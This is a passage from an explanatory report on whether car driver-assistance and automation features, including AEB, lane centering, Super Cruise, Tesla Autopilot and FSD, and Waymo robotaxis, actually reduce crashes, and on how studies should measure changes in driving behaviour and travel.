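Both measures are also daily counts. A car driven farther has more chances to speed, so the results depend on how well the analysis adjusted for distance.

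Buyers who choose warnings may differ from those who don't. If they were simply more careful, we would expect them to speed less with both kinds of warning, but they sped less with one and more with the other. These differences also grew every month, which suggests that the warnings have some effect, since a fixed difference between buyers would not grow. A carmaker could still have sold the two kinds in different packages to different customers, and only random assignment could fully rule this out.

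### Is urgency the reason?

Yang and colleagues explain the opposite results by how urgently each warning demands a response. They use a common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A forward collision or lane departure warning requires an immediate reaction, so it triggers System 1. The driver learns nothing from it and may come to rely on it and so take more risks. A blind spot warning usually leaves time for System 2, so drivers can consider what they nearly did and become more careful in general.

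The data fit this account, but the study compares only two groups of warnings, which also differ in other ways. A forward collision warning makes speeding less dangerous, because it helps a fast driver who is slow to notice stopped traffic. Blind spot detection does little to make speeding safer. Peltzman's theory therefore predicts more speeding with forward collision warnings and little change with blind spot detection, even if the difference between System 1 and System 2 plays no role.

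His theory doesn't predict the 9 percent drop in speeding with blind spot detection. The urgency account explains it better. A simpler possibility is that frequent warnings about hidden vehicles discourage people from weaving through traffic, which leaves them less opportunity to speed.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) further complicates the comparison. Every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had forward collision warning. If many of the cars that Yang and colleagues studied had both, some drivers may have behaved as they did because they knew the car could brake for them.

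The balloon experiment with warnings is also evidence against urgency as a general explanation, because people had time to deliberate and still took more risk when the warnings were more reliable. But that extra risk was mostly sensible, whereas a driver who speeds because of a warning may be making a mistake.

A better test would change the warning's urgency but not its purpose. Agarwal suggests in Texas McCombs that a car could repeat a lane departure warning after the driver has returned to the lane, when there is time to think about it. A carmaker could give the repeated warning to a random half of its cars. If those drivers sped less than other drivers, the result would support the urgency account, and if they sped just as much, Peltzman's explanation would look stronger.

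### False alarms and crashes at intersections

A protective feature has to detect rare emergencies among many ordinary situations. Suppose a car approaches other vehicles safely 100,000 times for every time a crash is imminent. If automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates by mistake in 1 of every 10,000 safe approaches, it will brake unnecessarily ten times for each real emergency. Waiting until a crash is almost certain reduces these mistakes but leaves less distance for braking.

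Braking without reason could cause a crash if the car behind is too close. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking* calls for better software to minimize such false positives. The mileage study found that other vehicles ran into cars with AEB slightly less often than cars without it, so false positives don't seem to cause many crashes overall. They could still do harm if they annoy drivers into turning the feature off.

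Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a car needs about 78 percent more distance to stop from 40 mph than from 30. AAA tested automatic emergency braking in four cars at both speeds in *Braking Bad Automatic Emergency Braking Absent When You Need It Most* (2022). At 30 mph, the cars avoided a stationary vehicle in 17 of 20 runs. At 40 mph, they avoided it only about 30 percent of the time, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Fail at Deadliest Crash Speeds* (2022), although they usually slowed substantially before impact.

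The same cars did not prevent any crashes when AAA tested them at intersections, either when turning left in front of an oncoming car or when another car crossed their path. These crashes are a large part of the problem that AEB might address. From 2016 to 2020, they accounted for 39.2 percent of deaths in crashes between two passenger vehicles, excluding crashes in which the striking vehicle had first skidded or left the road. The PARTS estimate of 49 percent covers only rear-end crashes, so it does not measure how well AEB prevents these intersection crashes.

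Cars have improved since then. AAA tested four 2026 models with AEB designed for intersections (Automotive Fleet, *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention*, 2026). All four avoided a crash in the standard left-turn tests, but three failed to avoid an oncoming vehicle that unexpectedly turned into their path.

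## Does convenience automation prevent crashes as well?

Partial automation may prevent some crashes, but no study has convincingly shown that it does. Cars equipped with it often crash less, but they may also have better headlights or emergency braking, and drivers tend to turn it on in easy conditions. Driverless taxis, which have no driver who might speed up or stop watching the road, crash much less often than human drivers.

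### The Nissan Rogue on freeways and slow streets

Cicchino tested whether partial automation prevents crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane keeping assistance do not. She linked data on the equipment in 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues to police crash reports from 17 states, and used odometer readings to estimate mileage. She compared crashes per mile between vehicles with different equipment, adjusting for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

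She counted rear-end crashes only when the Rogue struck the vehicle ahead. For lane departures, she counted single-car crashes and sideswipes between cars going the same way, but left out cars that were deliberately changing lanes, merging or turning. She looked first at freeways, where drivers are most likely to use partial automation.

Compared with Rogues that had no AEB, the rate of rear-end crashes on freeways was 49 percent lower with AEB alone, 54 percent lower with AEB and adaptive cruise control (ACC), and 62 percent lower with AEB and ProPILOT Assist. The rate for cars with ProPILOT Assist was therefore about 74 percent of the rate for cars with AEB alone (0.38 ÷ 0.51). The table shows this 26 percent reduction and the equivalent figures for other crashes, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

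| Cars with ProPILOT Assist, compared with | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| AEB alone (rear-end crashes) | 26% lower (0 to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20 to 59% lower) |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance alone (lane departures) | 25% lower (0 to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7 to 49% lower) |

ProPILOT Assist was probably not responsible for the borderline reduction in freeway crashes, because the reductions on slow streets were at least as large. The system should have much less effect on slow streets, since its lane centering works below 37 mph only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use such systems on local roads. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the reductions.

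Headlights may partly explain this. According to IIHS, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have headlights rated acceptable instead of poor, a difference that cuts single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent. On freeways in the dark, cars with ProPILOT Assist had 43 percent fewer lane departures than cars with lane keeping assistance alone. But Cicchino expected headlights to matter less for rear-end crashes, because drivers can see the taillights ahead. People who paid for the system may also have been more careful drivers.

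Cicchino did not know how often owners used ProPILOT Assist, or whether it was on when a car crashed. If crashes are spread evenly over the miles driven, then:

reduction across all freeway miles = share of miles with the system on × reduction while it is on

In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist that Cicchino cites, drivers used the system for an average of 8 to 20 percent of freeway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used their system for 20 percent of those miles, even a perfect system could cut freeway crashes by only 20 percent, less than the 26 percent in the table. A system that prevented a quarter of crashes while it was on would cut total freeway crashes by 5 percent, too little for this study to detect.

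The comparison with slow streets has a weakness, because Cicchino could not separate mileage by type of road. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did 50 percent of their driving on freeways and other owners did 40 percent, the first group would have 25 percent more freeway crashes per total mile for that reason alone, and 17 percent fewer crashes on other roads. Correcting for this would change the reduction in rear-end crashes from 26 to 41 percent on freeways, and from 43 to 32 percent on slow streets. Such a difference in driving is plausible, since some owners say partial automation leads them to take more long trips, and it could hide a real benefit on freeways. Even then, the cars would have far fewer rear-end crashes on slow streets, where the system does little.

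Cicchino also studied 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, but only their lane-departure crashes. On freeways, cars with partial automation had 11 percent fewer of these crashes than cars with lane keeping assistance alone, with a confidence interval from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more. Only 72 of these crashes involved a car with partial automation. All the systems she studied were early designs, and newer ones may perform better.

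### What insurance claims add

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, had already studied the same models using insurance claims. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8 percent less frequent for Rogues with AEB and forward collision warning than for Rogues without them. Adding ACC or ProPILOT Assist made no further difference.

The BMW results looked better for ACC. These claims were 13 percent less frequent with AEB and forward collision warning, and 25 percent less frequent when the cars also had ACC. But BMWs with ACC also had the more capable version of AEB described earlier, which could account for the whole difference, so Cicchino did not analyze rear-end crashes in BMWs. In the Rogue, which did not have this problem, adding ACC to AEB reduced freeway rear-end crashes by a further 10 percent, but the confidence interval ran from a 31 percent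 decrease to an 18 percent increase.

Adding partial automation to BMWs that already had AEB and ACC brought no further reduction in claims. However, insurance data are poorly suited to detecting one because they don't record the type of road and include many parking-lot bumps. Their advantage over crash rates per mile is that HLDI counts claims per year that a car is insured, so its figures include crashes on any extra trips the feature encourages.

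HLDI has since studied Mazdas, whose features came in successive bundles. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, the most noticeable additional reductions came from AEB that detects pedestrians and AEB that works in reverse. Mazda added ACC in the same bundle as lane departure warning and high beam assist (HLDI, 2025), so the study can't isolate the effect of ACC. In June 2026, Jermakian of IIHS told Motor1 that the institute still saw no benefit from ACC and lane centering in its data.

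### How many crashes could it prevent?

Even very good partial automation on freeways could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, about 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates, according to an IIHS analysis that Cicchino cites. If every car had partial automation and drivers used it for half of their interstate miles, a perfect system would prevent at most 3 percent of all crashes. If AEB and lane keeping assistance would have prevented a third of those anyway, the limit would fall to 2 percent. By comparison, AEB prevented 14.7 percent of all crashes in the earlier example.

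This ceiling applies only to the number of crashes. The share of deaths could be larger because interstate crashes happen at high speed. The ceiling also doesn't apply to newer systems that work on city streets, where most crashes happen.

### Super Cruise: few crashes and less hard braking

Researchers can measure the effect of partial automation more directly if they know when it was on. For *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (2022), Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues had this information for Cadillacs with Super Cruise. General Motors funded the study and employed three of the five researchers.

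The researchers found only eight relevant crashes on roads where Super Cruise could operate, and the system had been on around the time of one of them. Drivers used Super Cruise for about 18 percent of their miles on such roads, so if it had no effect, we would expect it to be involved in 1.4 of the eight crashes. Even a system that prevented every crash could not have produced a statistically significant result, because the chance of seeing no Super Cruise crashes among the eight would be about 20 percent (0.82^8) if the system had no effect. The researchers also compared equipped Cadillacs with similar ones without Super Cruise and found no significant difference.

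Because crashes are rare, researchers also study hard braking, which often means a driver noticed a problem late. In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues used data from 2,642 Cadillacs covering 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on. They compared these drives with drives by hand or with adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone, on the same stretch of road at a similar time of day. The odds of braking hard enough to lose about 6 mph each second were 1.7 times as high without Super Cruise.

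In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues studied 5,829 Cadillacs from the 2021 model year. They found 37 percent fewer hard-braking events with Super Cruise in mostly free-flowing traffic, and 22 percent fewer when traffic flowed freely only half the time. Drivers also changed lanes 54 to 75 percent less often. In free-flowing traffic, they drove no faster with Super Cruise than without it, unlike the Boston drivers using other systems.

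These findings make a benefit plausible, but there are reasons for caution. Lane centering may have contributed little, because ACC on its own cut the odds of hard braking by about 40 percent in the same model of Cadillac. Drivers also chose when to turn on Super Cruise, and they preferred light traffic. Because the cars did not transmit their distance from nearby vehicles, the matching could not fully account for how difficult each drive was.

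The third problem is that hard braking may happen just after the system switches off, so it would be left out of a count that covers only the miles with Super Cruise on. Super Cruise sometimes prompts the driver to take over, such as when it can no longer detect the lane markings. The first study found unusually hard braking in the five seconds after such handovers, except near exits or when the system had been prompting the driver to pay attention. Even after the researchers allowed for the gentle slowing that often follows a handover, the odds of hard braking were about 2.2 times as high as on matched drives. The data didn't show whether the driver or the car was braking.

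Neither study recorded a crash severe enough to trigger an automatic call for help while Super Cruise was on. But in the first study, the comparison cars had no such crash on the same kinds of road either. The researchers have planned a third study with 10,000 cars from the 2025 model year.

### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla has far more data on crashes with automation on, but its published rates can be misleading because people use Autopilot on safer roads. From mid-2018 to early 2021, Tesla's figures showed an average of 43 percent fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than with manual driving in cars with active safety features such as AEB. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much of this difference came from the roads.

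He used an earlier study in which 93 percent of Autopilot miles, but only 30 percent of manual miles, were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more. He treated these roads as freeways. In a national driving study, the crash rate was 2.01 times as high off freeways as on them, and 28 percent of miles were on freeways. Goodall adjusted both of Tesla's rates to that national mix. For early 2021, with the freeway crash rate set to 1, the calculation is:

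- Relative risk of the roads where people used Autopilot: 0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- Relative risk of the roads where people drove by hand: 0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71
- Relative risk of the national mix: 0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01 = 1.73
- Adjusted Autopilot rate: 23.9 × 1.73 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles
- Adjusted manual rate: 48.8 × 1.73 ÷ 1.71 ≈ 49.4 crashes per 100 million miles

The adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage in that quarter from 51 percent to 22 percent. Across all eleven quarters, the average advantage fell from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two of them Autopilot had the higher adjusted crash rate. The adjustment is rough because the data on where people used Autopilot came from fewer than 30 cars, many of them driven around Boston, and because Goodall had to assume that Tesla drivers faced the same difference in risk between roads as other drivers.

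Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), of the consulting firm Exponent, argue in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* that the evidence is more favorable. They applied Goodall's method to newer Tesla data and compared Autopilot with manual driving on highways. Autopilot had a lower crash rate throughout, with an estimated difference of about 21 percent at the start of the period that grew over time. But Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, points out that Tesla changed its categories in January 2022 and now reports only driving with and without Autopilot. The newer comparison could therefore credit Autopilot with some of the benefit of automatic emergency braking, if the manual miles include cars without it.

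Lennox and colleagues also reviewed other crash studies and found that every statistically significant result pointed to fewer crashes with partial automation. This evidence is weaker than it seems. For example, they count HLDI's finding of a lower claim rate for BMWs with partial automation, but HLDI found no additional reduction when partial automation was added to AEB and ACC. Protective features sold in the same package could explain the lower rate.

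### Full Self-Driving on city streets

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets, but it is still partial automation because the driver must supervise it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, covers nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in 2025. For each type of road, it compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. The table uses the North American results as EVWire reported them. Major collisions are mostly those severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device.

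| Type of road | Fewer major collisions with FSD | How much riskier manual miles would have to be to explain the whole difference |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 44.7% | 1.8 times |
| Arterials | 68.8% | 3.2 times |
| Urban roads | 49.6% | 2.0 times |
| Local streets | 40.3% | 1.7 times |

The last column shows how strong selection would have to be to explain the difference if FSD had no effect. On highways, FSD's collision rate was 55.3 percent of the manual rate, so manual driving would have to take place in conditions about 1.8 times as risky (1 ÷ 0.553). Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when conditions are easier. A driver may take over in heavy rain or a confusing construction zone, and any crash then counts as manual driving.

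Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, raised this problem and several others about an earlier Tesla report. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) noted that Tesla advertised seven times fewer major collisions with FSD, but compared it with the average American car, which was more than 12 years old. Compared with manually driven Teslas with active safety features, the advantage was about 1.8-fold. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash because FSD has made a mistake, Tesla counts the crash as manual.

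Selection could plausibly explain a factor of 1.8, since the national study found a factor of about 2 between freeways and other roads alone. It is a less plausible explanation for a factor of 3.2 among roads of the same type. Tesla's figures are therefore the best evidence so far that supervised automation can prevent crashes, but they don't establish how many it prevents. They also apply to a system very different from the one in a 2018 Rogue.

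### No benefit shown, or harm shown?

Failing to find a benefit does not mean that partial automation causes crashes. Cicchino's confidence interval for BMW lane departures includes both a sizable reduction and a modest increase. The PARTS study of police reports detected no change in road departures when cars had lane centering as well as lane keeping assistance. A real effect in either direction could be too small for these studies to detect.

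Some harm could also go undetected. The extra speeding in Boston implied about a 10 percent higher risk of a fatal crash, but Cicchino had only 73 freeway rear-end crashes involving Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, far too few to detect a change of that size. Longer following gaps could offset some of the danger from speed or distraction, leaving little net change.

Crash counts also don't show whether convenience automation prevents crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. But people are also using these systems far more. According to Teslarati (2026), Tesla owners drove 2.25 billion miles with FSD in 2024 and 4.25 billion in 2025. That much growth could raise the number of crashes by almost 90 percent even if the risk per mile stayed the same. A monthly total without mileage therefore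 can't show that automation makes driving more dangerous, although an individual crash can reveal a dangerous design.

Carmakers therefore have little basis for selling older freeway systems as safety equipment, but critics have no good crash data showing that these systems make driving more dangerous overall. Someone buying a car for safety should look for good automatic emergency braking (AEB) first.

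### Driverless cars

A driverless car removes the main problem with partial automation, because it doesn't depend on a person who might stop watching. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often, and that other vehicles ran into them 40 percent less often. Injury crashes were 81 percent less common.

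The main difficulty was making the crash counts comparable, because companies had to report even minor scrapes involving automated cars, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, including 89 crashes involving Waymo cars, 64 of which happened while the car was driving without a human supervisor. This method may understate Waymo's advantage, because people don't always report crashes that they should.

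Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 percent below the rate for human drivers, which works out to about 4 per million. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent. The results also varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

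We can't use the difference between Waymo and partial automation to measure how much harm inattentive drivers cause, because Waymo's cars also have different sensors and software and operate only in selected areas. Waymo's record also doesn't show that a system designed for constant human supervision would be safe without it.

Passengers can still change how much they travel. By the earlier break-even formula, travel would have to rise by 0.68 ÷ 0.32, or about 213 percent, to offset a 68 percent cut in the crash rate. The Sacramento households with chauffeurs increased their vehicle miles by 60 percent. If people did the same with driverless cars that were as safe as Waymo's, they would have about half as many crashes as before (0.32 × 1.60 ≈ 0.51).

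## How can a study count the behavior and travel that a feature changes?

Crash counts from real roads reflect changes in how people drive, since drivers who watch the road less will crash more often. They reflect changes in how much people drive only if researchers count crashes per car or per person instead of per mile. Most of the large studies described so far measured crashes per mile or used a method that cancels out extra travel, so they could miss harm from trips that a feature encourages.

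### Three effects of the same feature

A feature's "effect on crashes" can mean any of these:

- Fixed-behavior effect: the change in crashes per mile if people drove exactly as before.
- Per-mile effect: the change in crashes per mile once people have adapted.
- Total effect: the change in all harm from driving, including harm on extra trips.

A hypothetical lane centering system would prevent 12 percent of crashes if nobody changed their behavior. If drivers respond by watching the road less, and this raises the risk of each mile by 8 percent, crashes per mile fall by only 5 percent, because 0.88 × 1.08 ≈ 0.95. If easier driving also leads people to travel 10 percent more, total crashes rise by 4.5 percent, because 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045. The carmaker could still honestly report a 12 percent benefit from tests that hold behavior and travel constant.

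An engineer who wants to improve the sensors needs the fixed-behavior effect. The per-mile effect matters more to someone deciding whether to turn the system on for a trip they would make anyway. A government deciding whether to require the feature needs the total effect and the value of the extra travel.

Total harm also includes harm to people outside the car. In *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023) distinguish devices that make crashes milder, such as airbags, from devices that make them rarer. In their model, an owner who drives less carefully because of an airbag puts other people at more risk, and the airbag doesn't protect those people. A device that makes crashes rarer also protects other people, unless the owner's carelessness cancels the benefit. A study that counts only injuries inside the equipped car would miss this difference.

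### What different crash rates measure

| Measure | Includes changes in driving? | Includes extra travel? | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided on a test track | No | No | Fixed-behavior effect |
| Crashes per mile | Yes | No | Per-mile effect |
| Quasi-induced exposure | Mostly | No | Per-mile effect |
| Claims per insured year | Yes | Yes | Total effect |
| Crashes per vehicle | Yes | Yes | Total effect, if the cars have been on the road equally long |

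Quasi-induced exposure, the method PARTS used with police reports, cancels out extra travel. It also cancels out some changes in driving. For example, a driver who brakes late and hard may hit the car ahead more often and may also be hit from behind more often.

PARTS checked quasi-induced exposure against actual mileage for the same cars. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 50 percent using mileage and 48 percent using quasi-induced exposure. For lane keeping assistance, the reductions in road departures were 13 and 15 percent, respectively, but the mileage estimate was so imprecise that it was consistent with anything from a 25 percent increase to a 40 percent reduction. The close match for AEB supports the method but doesn't rule out differences between the people who buy cars with and without AEB, which would affect both calculations.

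Dividing by miles can also make a feature look protective when it isn't. In an earlier example, 10 percent more miles, all on interstates, meant only about 4 percent more crashes. If a convenience feature with no effect on safety led to that extra driving, crashes per mile would fall by almost 6 percent (1.038 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.944). Researchers can avoid this error by comparing crash rates on the same kind of road, but they need to know where people drove. PARTS had only each car's total mileage.

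Claims per insured year include crashes on the extra trips, but they also include crashes on trips moved from another car. If a couple started using their new car for trips they used to make in their old one, the new car would have more crashes each year even if the couple drove no more than before. Counting crashes for the whole household would solve this.

### Accidents in Texas

Maheshri and colleagues counted Texas accidents from 2010 to 2018 for each model year and trim level (the version of a model, such as basic or luxury), without dividing by miles driven. They reasoned that driver assistance could change how much people drive, so a rate per mile would mix its effect on accidents with its effect on travel. Their results are therefore closest to the total effect.

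Trim levels helped the researchers separate the effect of the equipment from differences among buyers. The luxury version of the Acura MDX got driver assistance in the 2015 model year and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version never got it during the study. The researchers could therefore test whether accidents fell more between the 2014 and 2015 model years for the luxury version than for the others. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between luxury and basic buyers and of changes that affected every MDX.

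In the March 2024 version of the paper, Maheshri and colleagues found that driver assistance cut all accidents by 57 percent and fatal accidents by 66 percent. These figures are too large to be plausible. In the PARTS mileage data, cars without AEB struck the vehicle ahead about 0.22 times per million miles, while the study's cars had about 2.17 crashes of all kinds per million miles. Striking crashes were therefore about a tenth of the total, and AEB, which prevents half of them, would cut a car's crashes by about 5 percent. (The earlier figure of 14.7 percent came from a hypothetical in which every car had AEB. A single car with AEB can still be hit from behind.)

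The Texas package also included adaptive cruise control (ACC), lane departure warning and blind spot detection. None of the evidence on those features suggests they could prevent another half of all crashes.

In the version published in May 2026, Maheshri and colleagues report much smaller estimates: 14 percent fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11 percent fewer multivehicle accidents. The standard error for multivehicle accidents implies a reduction of about 4 to 18 percent, which is compatible with what AEB could achieve. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. For fatal multivehicle accidents, the range runs from a 22 percent decrease to a 28 percent increase.

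A change in the comparison probably explains much of the drop. The 2024 equation had no term for a car's model year or for the number of cars on the road, and cars with driver assistance were usually the newest. For example, 1,000 older luxury cars might be on the road all year while dealers sell 1,000 new ones evenly through the year. If each car has a 5 percent chance of an accident in a full year, the older cars will have about 50 accidents and the new ones about 25, even though the new cars are no safer. The 2026 analysis compares versions from the same model year in the same calendar year, which largely avoids this problem.

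The correction also matters for policy. In 2024 the researchers calculated from their estimate for fatal accidents that a motorist should be willing to pay about $6,640 for driver assistance, more than the $4,248 average cost of a basic package. About half of fatal accidents in Texas involved a single vehicle, so the 2026 results imply about a sixth fewer fatal accidents overall. By the same calculation, the package would be worth about $1,650, not counting the injuries and repairs it prevents.

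The 2026 version adds the odometer check described earlier. Its best estimate is that cars with driver assistance covered 4 percent more miles, with a plausible range from 4 percent fewer to 13 percent more. If 4 percent is right, multivehicle accidents fell by about 14 percent per mile (0.89 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.86), compared with 11 percent in total.

The researchers also used data on more than 200,000 owners to check whether different people started buying the luxury versions once driver assistance was available. They found mostly small differences in characteristics such as income and household size. But carmakers may have added other improvements, such as better headlights, in the same model year. The study also can't separate the effects of AEB and ACC. If AEB and the warnings cut accidents by 13 percent and ACC raised them by 2 percent, the package would still cut them by about 11 percent (0.87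 × 1.02 ≈ 0.89).

### Recording when each feature is on

Data on when drivers used each feature would help separate the features' effects. The Super Cruise studies used such records, and PARTS has named measuring the miles driven with each feature on as an important next step. The main difficulty is getting the data. As Scanlon points out, for some technologies only the developers have the necessary information, so outside researchers depend on them to release it. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, carmakers with about 90 percent of new vehicle sales in the United States, including Tesla, now take part in PARTS. Their participation could make such a study possible.

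Researchers can measure how much people drive without detailed trip records, which raise privacy concerns. PARTS estimated mileage from odometer readings that dealers recorded or cars transmitted. When it had readings from before and after a date, its estimate for that date was usually off by no more than 500 miles, even if the readings were two years apart. One reading a year may be enough for many studies.

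Even perfect records of use would leave out part of the effect. If a driver takes a trip because the car has partial automation, the records show the miles driven with the system on, but not that the driver would otherwise have stayed home.

### Learning from software updates

Carmakers can add a feature to cars that people already own, which lets researchers compare the same cars before and after. Tesla did this in October 2015 with Autosteer, the lane centering part of Autopilot. In the report that closed its 2017 investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA found that the number of crashes per mile that set off an airbag fell by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was installed. NHTSA counted all miles after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on, which avoids the problem that drivers use the system on easier roads.

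*NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found that NHTSA had left many miles out of its comparison of crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed. Quality Control Systems Corp. published the paper after suing the government for the data. NHTSA had counted 86 airbag crashes in 65 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 236 million miles after it. For 8,881 of the 43,781 cars, however, there was a gap between the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it, and NHTSA left out the miles driven in that gap. This shrank the "before" mileage most in cars that had little of it to begin with, which made the crash rate before Autosteer look too high.

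For example, if cars have 80 crashes in 100 million miles, but 40 million of those miles are missing from the data, the apparent rate is 1.33 crashes per million miles instead of 0.80. If all miles are recorded after an update, the crash rate would seem to fall by 40 percent even if the update had no effect.

The exact mileage when Autosteer was installed was available for only 5,714 cars. Among these, the crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. These cars were only 13 percent of the total and may have been unusual, so the increase doesn't show that Autosteer was dangerous. Quality Control Systems Corp. itself doubted the data, partly because cars with more miles seemed less likely to have had a crash.

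HLDI also studied Teslas before and after Autopilot was available, but it used insurance claims. Electrek (2018) reported that Model S cars with the first version of Tesla's sensors had 11 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and 21 percent fewer for injuries to other people, than older cars without the sensors. These reductions reflect all the driver assistance features together. To isolate Autopilot, HLDI compared claims before and after Tesla turned it on, according to CollisionWeek (2018). Claims for damage to the insured car fell by 13 percent, but no other type of claim changed significantly. If Autopilot had stopped many cars from hitting other vehicles, we would expect claims for damage to those vehicles to have fallen too.

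Simple before-and-after comparisons are weak because other things change at the same time. Owners get used to a new car, seasons change, and the carmaker may improve AEB in the same update. A staggered release largely solves this. If a carmaker sent lane centering to a randomly chosen half of its cars in January and to the rest a year later, researchers could compare the two halves during that year, though half the customers would have to wait a year for the feature. Neither Tesla study had such a comparison.

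### Giving a feature to randomly chosen drivers

Random assignment would remove differences between buyers, and researchers could then measure mileage and total crashes directly. The Munich taxi study used random assignment, but none of the crash studies of partial automation described above did.

The main obstacle is the size of the trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent change in crashes, a trial would need about 6,000 crashes in each group. At 2.17 crashes per million miles and 10,000 miles a year, that means about 275,000 cars in each group for a year. A large carmaker could do this through software, but a university could not. Changes in travel are much easier to detect. If drivers' annual mileage has a standard deviation of 6,000 miles, about 2,300 cars in each group would be enough to detect an increase of 500 miles.

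Withholding AEB from randomly chosen drivers would be hard to justify, because it prevents half of the crashes it targets. Maheshri and colleagues note that federal rules will require AEB in all new American cars and light trucks from fall 2029. Partial automation raises fewer ethical problems, because carmakers already sell it as an option and nobody has shown that doing without it is dangerous. All the cars in a trial could have AEB, and a random half could also get ACC and lane centering.

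A carmaker that didn't want to withhold the feature from paying customers could offer it free to a random group. Researchers would compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the feature. Suppose the offer raised the share of users from 20 to 60 percent. The difference between the groups would be only 40 percent as large as the effect on people who used the feature because of the offer, so the trial would need about six times as many cars as one in which everyone offered the feature used it and nobody else did.

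Even a randomized trial can't measure the effect a feature would have if drivers didn't change their behavior, because drivers in the trial would adapt. For automatic emergency braking, a carmaker could turn the feature on in all the cars but tell only a random half of the owners. Owners who didn't know about it would have less reason to change how they drove, at least until it braked for them.

### Crashes the feature can't affect

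An easier check is to look at crashes that the feature could not have prevented. If cars with the feature have fewer of those too, something else must explain at least part of the difference. Cicchino's comparison of freeways with slow streets used this check. It requires crash reports detailed enough to show which crashes the feature could have prevented, but no new equipment or cooperation from drivers.

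The same idea can help measure extra travel. If lane centering leads people to drive more, other vehicles should hit their cars more often per year, though not necessarily more often per mile. Researchers could look for this increase in existing insurance data.

However, Maheshri and Winston (2026) point out in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that skilled and attentive drivers avoid some collisions that would have been another driver's fault. The drivers who are hit are therefore not a random sample of those on the road. If lane centering made people less attentive, other vehicles might hit them more often even if they drove no farther.

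They also criticize the alternatives, because simulators involve no real danger, and people who agree to have cameras in their cars may be unusually careful or may behave better because they are being watched. They conclude that research based on individual crash reports can't support sound policy. That seems too strong for AEB, since PARTS estimated nearly the same effect whether or not it accounted for mileage, and AEB prevented fewer real crashes in cars that failed a track test. The objection is more serious for convenience features, which are more likely to change how and where people drive.

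### Following drivers long enough

Habits take time to form, so a short study can miss most of a change in behavior. Yang and colleagues found that speeding rose by 0.32 percent a month with lane departure and forward collision warnings. A one-month study would hardly detect that rise, but if the trend continued for three years, speeding would increase by about 12 percent (1.0032^36 ≈ 1.12). Travel may take even longer to change, because people rarely move house or take a job farther away within a few months of buying a car.

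Maheshri and colleagues found that driver assistance reduced accidents less in the first model year that had it than in later model years. Drivers may have learned to use it better, or carmakers may have improved it. The researchers could not tell which, because each model year had different owners.

Following the same owners for several years would help, but carmakers keep changing the software during that time, as the Volvo trial showed. PARTS also found that dealers and cars report mileage less often as the cars age. Many owners also eventually sell the car.

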